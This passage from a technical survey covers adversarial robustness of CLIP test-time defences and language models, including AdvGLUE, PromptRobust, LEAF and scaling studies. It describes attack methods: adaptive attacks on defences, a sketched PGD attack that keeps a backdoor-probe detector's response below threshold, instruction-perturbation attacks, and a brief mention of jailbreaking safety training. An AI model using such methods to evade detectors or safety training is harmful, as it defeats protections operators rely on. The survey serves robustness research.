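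Even the adaptive scores are upper bounds. The attack on MAC uses a crude gradient, and a better approximation might lower the 17.5%. An attacker could also try both lure and avoid on each picture and keep whichever works, which would leave ATAC with at most 7.7%. Su and Balogh tested TTC, a competing defence, while the adaptive results for ATAC and MAC come from the teams that designed them. Researchers usually have more reason to look for flaws in a competing defence than in their own, so the scores for ATAC and MAC are more likely to be too high than TTC's.

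Kim and Um also report scores of 36.2% for R-TPT and 2.4% for TTC under the attack on MAC. Because that attack was designed for MAC, R-TPT's score is not evidence that it resists adaptive attacks. An adaptive attack on R-TPT would have to account for its prompt update and its 64 copies of each picture. This would take more computation, but that alone wouldn't make R-TPT robust.

The design of Backdoor as Probe suggests an adaptive attack. Its detector measures one layer's response in a fixed direction, and an attacker who knew that direction could compute the response and its gradient. The attacker could then use PGD to search for images that fool the classifier while keeping the response below the detection threshold. An experiment would be needed to show whether enough such images exist within a small radius.

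### The case for test-time defences

One advantage of these methods is that they need no adversarial training, although they do need extra computation for every picture. In Su and Balogh's measurements, plain CLIP took 3.6 seconds to classify 1,000 pictures, while ATAC took 18.4 seconds, TTC 20.7 and R-TPT 916. ATAC and TTC could be fast enough for many services, but R-TPT is about 250 times slower than plain CLIP.

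Defences added at inference also preserve more accuracy on unaltered images. MAC lowers it by 0.2 points on average, the two-step version of TTC by 1.8 and ATAC by 2.4, while TeCoA fine-tuned on TinyImageNet lowers it by 21. These losses do not depend on what the attacker knows. If attacks are rare, an operator may reasonably prefer a defence that stops only unsophisticated attackers to one that makes the system less accurate for ordinary users.

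Test-time defences can also make fine-tuned models more robust. Under PGD at 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy from 26.5% to 29.1% for TeCoA, from 28.8% to 30.8% for PMG-AFT and from 20.0% to 33.9% for FARE, while clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point. Xing and colleagues attribute FARE's larger gain to its greater sensitivity to small changes, which makes the counterattack more effective.

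The attacker in that test knew the fine-tuned weights but not about TTC, so the same objection applies to the gains. The combination could be less robust than the fine-tuned model alone. The counterattack can change a picture by four times the attacker's radius, in a direction that depends on the picture, and an attacker who knew about it might be able to steer it towards a wrong answer.

### Comparing them with fine-tuned models

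Published tables often list test-time defences next to fine-tuning methods such as TeCoA and FARE, but the scores measure different things. The attacker of a fine-tuned model has full access to the model that would be deployed and uses its gradients. The attack on a test-time defence uses the gradients of only part of the system.

The comparison is fairer when every attacker has full knowledge. The next table compares the defences under this condition on the six datasets where Su and Balogh ran their adaptive attacks, using ViT-B/32 and a radius of 4/255. The fine-tuned models were trained on TinyImageNet at the same radius. For TTC and ATAC, the last column shows the result of the lure attack.

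| System | Clean | Attacker knows the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 60.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA4 | 32.5% | 6.8% |
| PMG-AFT4 | 34.1% | 7.6% |
| FARE4 | 43.8% | 3.3% |
| TTC | 54.7% | 1.1% |
| ATAC | 57.3% | 7.7% |

ATAC's lead over PMG-AFT4 shrinks from 72 points to almost nothing, and TTC falls behind all three fine-tuned models. ATAC still looks attractive here because of its clean accuracy, but the fine-tuned models in this comparison are weak versions. A FARE encoder of the same size, fine-tuned on the full ImageNet at 4/255, averaged 23.5% at that radius on a different list of 13 datasets. This is also higher than MAC's 17.5% under adaptive attack, although the lists of datasets differ too much for a firm ranking.

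If evaluators instead assumed that every attacker knows only plain CLIP, they would have to test the fine-tuned models on images prepared on plain CLIP too, and those models would probably do much better than in the published tables. Schlarmann and colleagues made images that fooled an assistant with a plain CLIP encoder, but the same images barely harmed LLaVA with FARE4. If this also holds for classification, a fine-tuned model would keep most of its clean accuracy. In the comparison by Xing and colleagues at 1/255, the FARE model's clean accuracy is 51.0%, well above TTC's 39.2% under attack.

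The published scores of test-time defences therefore don't belong in the same column as those of fine-tuned models. A table covering both would need one column for attacks prepared on plain CLIP and another for attacks on the complete system, with every method tested against both.

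## Zero-shot robustness of language models

A language model can attempt a task from a written instruction alone, so it is often used zero-shot in the same sense as CLIP. Robust accuracy is defined in almost the same way, but it is much harder to decide which changes to the input to allow. A photograph of a bear still shows a bear after a few colour values are raised by 1, but changing one letter in a text can change its meaning, as when "bear" becomes "beer".

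### What an attacker may change

The closest equivalent of the perturbation radius is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. It can count characters or tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. If d is this distance, k the limit and C(x) the set of texts that keep the relevant meaning of x, the attacker may use any text z with

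$$d(x,z) \le k \quad \text{and} \quad z \in C(x)$$

Nobody has an exact test for C(x), so researchers use approximate rules. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) adopts one that forbids changes that create a new English word. Without this rule, the paper's attack changed "stop sign" to "shop sign" and "bananas" to "bandanas". The rule still allowed "surf board" to become "smurf board", because the dictionary used has no entry for "smurf". Replacing whole words is more likely to change the meaning, and the paper cites one such attack that did so in 56.5% of cases.

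Robust accuracy on text can be measured exactly at k = 1, whereas for images PGD gives only an upper bound. A sentence of 100 characters has 201 places for a single edit (the characters themselves and the gaps around them). With an alphabet of 100 characters, that makes about 20,000 altered sentences, few enough for a computer to try them all. At k = 2 there are hundreds of millions of combinations, so evaluators have to search for the harmful ones.

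### AdvGLUE: altered inputs

GLUE is a standard collection of English language-understanding tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, a different team from the one behind ΔCLIP, built an adversarial version called AdvGLUE from five of those tasks:

1. Take existing test questions, such as whether a film review is positive or whether a sentence answers a question.
2. Alter each one with automatic attacks that misspell words, replace them with similar ones or rearrange the sentence, until a model trained on the task gets it wrong. The team used three such models, based on the language models BERT and RoBERTa.
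3. Keep the altered question only if it also fools the other two models. For attacks on single words, discard it if more than 15% of the words have changed.
4. Show it to five people, and keep it only if at least four agree on the answer and their answer is the original one.
5. Add questions with distracting text and questions that people wrote to be difficult. These skip the filters.

One item pairs a question about the population of the Dutch Republic before an emigration with a sentence that breaks off just before giving the number, so the sentence doesn't answer the question. After an attack added a random web link to the question, all three models classified the sentence as answering it.

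Wang and colleagues state that about 90% of the automatically altered questions had changed in meaning or misled people, but their own breakdown supports a lower figure. Automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the questions, and people then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest. That is still more than half, so unfiltered text attacks can make a model look much less robust than it is.

In the first results, the language model ELECTRA averaged 93.2% on GLUE but 41.7% on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa scored highest on AdvGLUE, with 60.9%, down from 92.7% on GLUE. These scores aren't zero-shot, because the models had trained on GLUE's training data. AdvGLUE is a zero-shot test only if the model gets an instruction and no training on the tasks.

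The drop also reflects how the questions were selected and written, not only the effect of small changes. As with ImageNet-A, AdvGLUE's makers selected examples that particular models got wrong. Some of the human-written questions have no unaltered version. One gives a sentence about the jobs of Tony and Marilyn and asks for Tony's profession, which is an ordinary reading problem. DeBERTa scored 74.9% on the questions with typos but only 22.8% on one set of human-written ones.

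Pairing each altered input with its original avoids this problem. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), which tests compressed language models on a successor called AdvGLUE++, computes the drop over N pairs as

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f(x_i^{\mathrm{adv}})=y_i]\Big)$$

Each indicator is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an attack changes 10 of 100 answers from right to wrong and 4 others from wrong to right, Δ is 6 points. Robust accuracy falls by 10 points because it doesn't count the 4 corrections.

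### PromptRobust: altered instructions

A language model's input usually has two parts, an instruction and the item it applies to. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered only the instruction, because one damaged instruction can spoil the answers to a whole dataset rather than to a single item. They wanted the changes to imitate ordinary typing errors and odd wording, but they used attack algorithms to find harmful ones. Their benchmark is also known as PromptBench, although *PromptBench* (2023) uses that name for a broader evaluation library.

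For an attack A, the performance drop rate compares the total score M over a dataset with the altered and the original instruction:

$$\mathrm{PDR} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{(x,y)} M\big(f(A(P),x),\,y\big)}{\sum_{(x,y)} M\big(f(P,x),\,y\big)}$$

If a model solves 80 problems with the original instruction and 60 with the altered one, the drop rate is 25%. A negative rate means the alteration helped.

The next table shows how seven attacks changed the instruction "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem". The drop rates are averages over several models and instructions, given for all 13 datasets and for the mathematics dataset alone.

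| Attack | Change in the example | Drop, all datasets | Drop, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | "instructorr", "answers" | 21% | 18% |
| DeepWordBug | "iestructor", "answex" | 17% | 14% |
| TextFooler | "prof" for "instructor", "address" for "answer" | 31% | 49% |
| BertAttack | "sum" for "answer" | 33% | 42% |
| CheckList | adds "KjPJJ2a7RB" | 12% | 15% |
| StressTest | adds "and false is not true" | 11% | 13% |
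| Translation from another language | "Compute the result of" | 22% | 23% |

The two attacks that replace whole words reduce performance the most, but they are also the most likely to change the task. For example, a model told to calculate the sum may follow that instruction by adding the numbers in a multiplication problem. This may explain why these attacks reduce performance so much in mathematics. Five people judged a sample of 100 altered instructions and accepted at least 85% on average. Zhu and colleagues report that leaving out the unacceptable ones didn't change their conclusions. The translated instruction is a cleaner test, because "Compute the result of" asks for the same thing as the original.

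Average drops ranged from 8% for GPT-4 and UL2 to 69% for Vicuna, with ChatGPT at 18%. GPT-4's figure comes from a weaker test. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so the team reused instructions altered to fool ChatGPT. Such instructions work poorly on other models. When the team tested the ChatGPT instructions on T5, the drop averaged about 3% over the seven attacks, compared with 13% for instructions altered to fool T5.

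Models were also less robust zero-shot than with examples. Adding three solved examples to the instruction reduced the average drop from about a third to about a fifth. The model can probably infer the task from the examples even when the instruction is garbled.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Small changes to the input still make newer language models less accurate, though the reported losses are mostly smaller than those of older models. *Brittlebench* (2026) altered questions from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU and GPQA. Typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by several percentage points, even for the largest models tested. Paraphrases written by a language model did little harm and sometimes raised the scores of open-weight models. One explanation in the paper is that the paraphrases replace unusual wording with standard wording, which would make the questions easier.

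*Brittlebench* measures how far accuracy drops under the worst-scoring alteration in each group. Robust accuracy would fall at least as far, because an attacker can choose the most harmful alteration for each question.

Researchers disagree about whether some types of alteration are consistently worse than others. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) finds that none are, and that changes such as replacing spaces with tabs have only a minor effect. The models it tested were also far more robust than a random baseline on film reviews and yes-or-no questions. Its findings may differ from those of *Brittlebench* partly because the two used different alterations, since replacing spaces with tabs doesn't damage words the way typos do.

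Even small drops in accuracy matter when people use benchmarks to choose a model. *perturber* (2026) cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which accuracy fell by up to 12% and a single alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. It also notes that each research team writes its own code to introduce typos and rewordings, so robustness scores from different studies aren't directly comparable. *perturber* provides 68 standard alterations to address this.

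Strong models still make mistakes when a task is more heavily disguised. *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) used GPT-4o to rewrite mathematics problems to look like programming tasks, at three levels of disguise, the hardest of which presents the problem as a bug report. From easiest to hardest, GPT-5 classified 98%, 98% and 64% of the problems as mathematics, and the smaller GPT-5-Nano 93%, 64% and 34%. These are complete rewrites rather than small perturbations, and a mathematics problem inside a bug report is arguably partly a programming task.

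### LEAF: a robust text encoder for CLIP

The experiments on language models so far measure robustness but don't train for it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues did both with CLIP's text encoder, which earlier work on robust CLIP had left undefended. Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to text. It trains the encoder to give an altered caption the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered one:

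$$\min_{\theta}\sum_i \;\max_{\substack{d(x_i,z)\le k\\ z\in C(x_i)}} \big\|\psi_{\theta}(z)-\psi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

PGD can't solve the inner problem, because there is no such thing as a small step from one letter to another. LEAF searches by trial instead:

1. Pick 50 random places in the caption and try a space in each.
2. Keep the place where the space moves the embedding furthest.
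3. Try 50 random characters there, and keep the one that moves the embedding furthest.

This attack takes 3.2 seconds for 128 captions, compared with 15 to 118 seconds for versions of a stronger attack called Charmer. In a short trial, models trained with either attack were about equally robust. The team then trained the final encoders on 80,000 web captions, each with one character changed.

CLIP classified each text by comparing it with one picture per class, such as a picture for sports news, and choosing the class whose picture was most similar. The table compares the original ViT-L/14 with a version that combines LEAF's text encoder and a FARE image encoder. The Charmer attack could change one character of each text.

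| Dataset | CLIP clean | CLIP attacked | LEAF + FARE clean | LEAF + FARE attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 74.4% | 44.7% | 78.0% | 63.2% |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.2% | 6.8% | 71.9% | 23.2% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 61.6% | 13.7% | 61.4% | 31.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 80.9% | 21.0% | 82.0% | 43.8% |

LEAF trained only on captions, so this is zero-shot adversarial robustness in the same sense as for images. The text encoder accounts for most of the improvement on AG-News. With FARE's image encoder alone, accuracy under attack was 44.5%. LEAF also improved robustness when each class was represented by a sentence instead of pictures, raising attacked accuracy on AG-News from 17.9% to 34.7%, though clean accuracy was only 53.5%.

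The scores on reviews remain low, but some of the attacks may be unfair because these classification tests didn't use the rule against new English words. Changing one letter can therefore reverse an opinion, as when "not funny" becomes "now funny". A news topic is less likely to depend on a single letter.

The rule mattered more during training. Without it, attacked accuracy on AG-News rose further, to 66.3%, but clean accuracy on ImageNet fell to 65.5%, compared with 72.6% with the rule. An encoder that learns to treat "bear" and "beer" alike can no longer separate them as classes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the embeddings of ImageNet class names moved closer together.

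They trained the two encoders separately and attacked either the image or the text, never both at once. They acknowledge that a joint attack might still succeed. A joint attack is of little concern if the operator writes the class texts, but an attacker can control both inputs to a service that checks whether a user's caption matches their picture.

### Transfer between attacks and the effect of scale

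Larger language models aren't reliably more robust. For *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters on classification tasks. They added a few tokens to the end of each text, using the model's gradient to choose tokens that would cause an error. On film reviews, the attack changed almost all of the smallest model's correct answers to wrong ones, but fewer than 20% of those from the largest model in the same family. But on spam detection, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable than one with 124 million. Zhu and colleagues also found that larger Llama 2 models were usually, but not always, more robust to altered instructions.

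Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%. Larger models needed fewer training examples but more computation to reach a given level of robustness. For a model of fixed size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation favoured the attacker, though less so for larger models.

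Howe and colleagues also changed the attack after training, with mixed results:

- **A weaker attack in the same place.** The protection carried over well at all sizes, much as image models trained at a large radius resist attacks at a smaller one.
- **The same attack slightly before the end of the text.** Large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving.
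- **The same attack at the beginning.** No model was reliably protected.

In text, a defence can depend on where the extra tokens appear, as in the last result. The usual image tests have no close parallel, because the attacker may change every pixel and training therefore covers every position.

These experiments provide little evidence about transfer to new tasks, because Howe and colleagues trained and tested each classifier on the same task. In their one test of text generation, larger models were also better at resisting attempts to bypass their safety training. The researchers attribute this to the safety training rather than to size itself.

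### No clear list of unseen tasks

Researchers can usually name the source dataset of a robust CLIP model and test the model on other datasets. This is rarely possible for general-purpose language models, because they are trained on enormous, often undisclosed text collections and then on instructions for many tasks. A PGD image is also a new kind of disturbance for CLIP, whereas a misspelled question is not new to a language model, since ordinary web text contains many typos.

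T5 and UL2, two of the more robust models in PromptRobust's first results, had been fine-tuned on many public datasets rewritten as instructions, probably including some of the datasets in the benchmark. This training may have let them infer the task from the test item even when the instruction was damaged. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such fine-tuning may improve robustness, but their test can't separate that effect from familiarity with the task.

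Tasks generated by a program could help. Howe and colleagues used one that asks whether the first word of a text is longer than the second. A rule determines the correct answer, and they designed the task so that the attack can't change that answer, so nobody has to judge whether the text kept its meaning. Evaluators could invent new rules after a model's training has ended and give the model only an instruction. The tasks would be artificial, but evaluators could be much more confident that the model hadn't seen them before.
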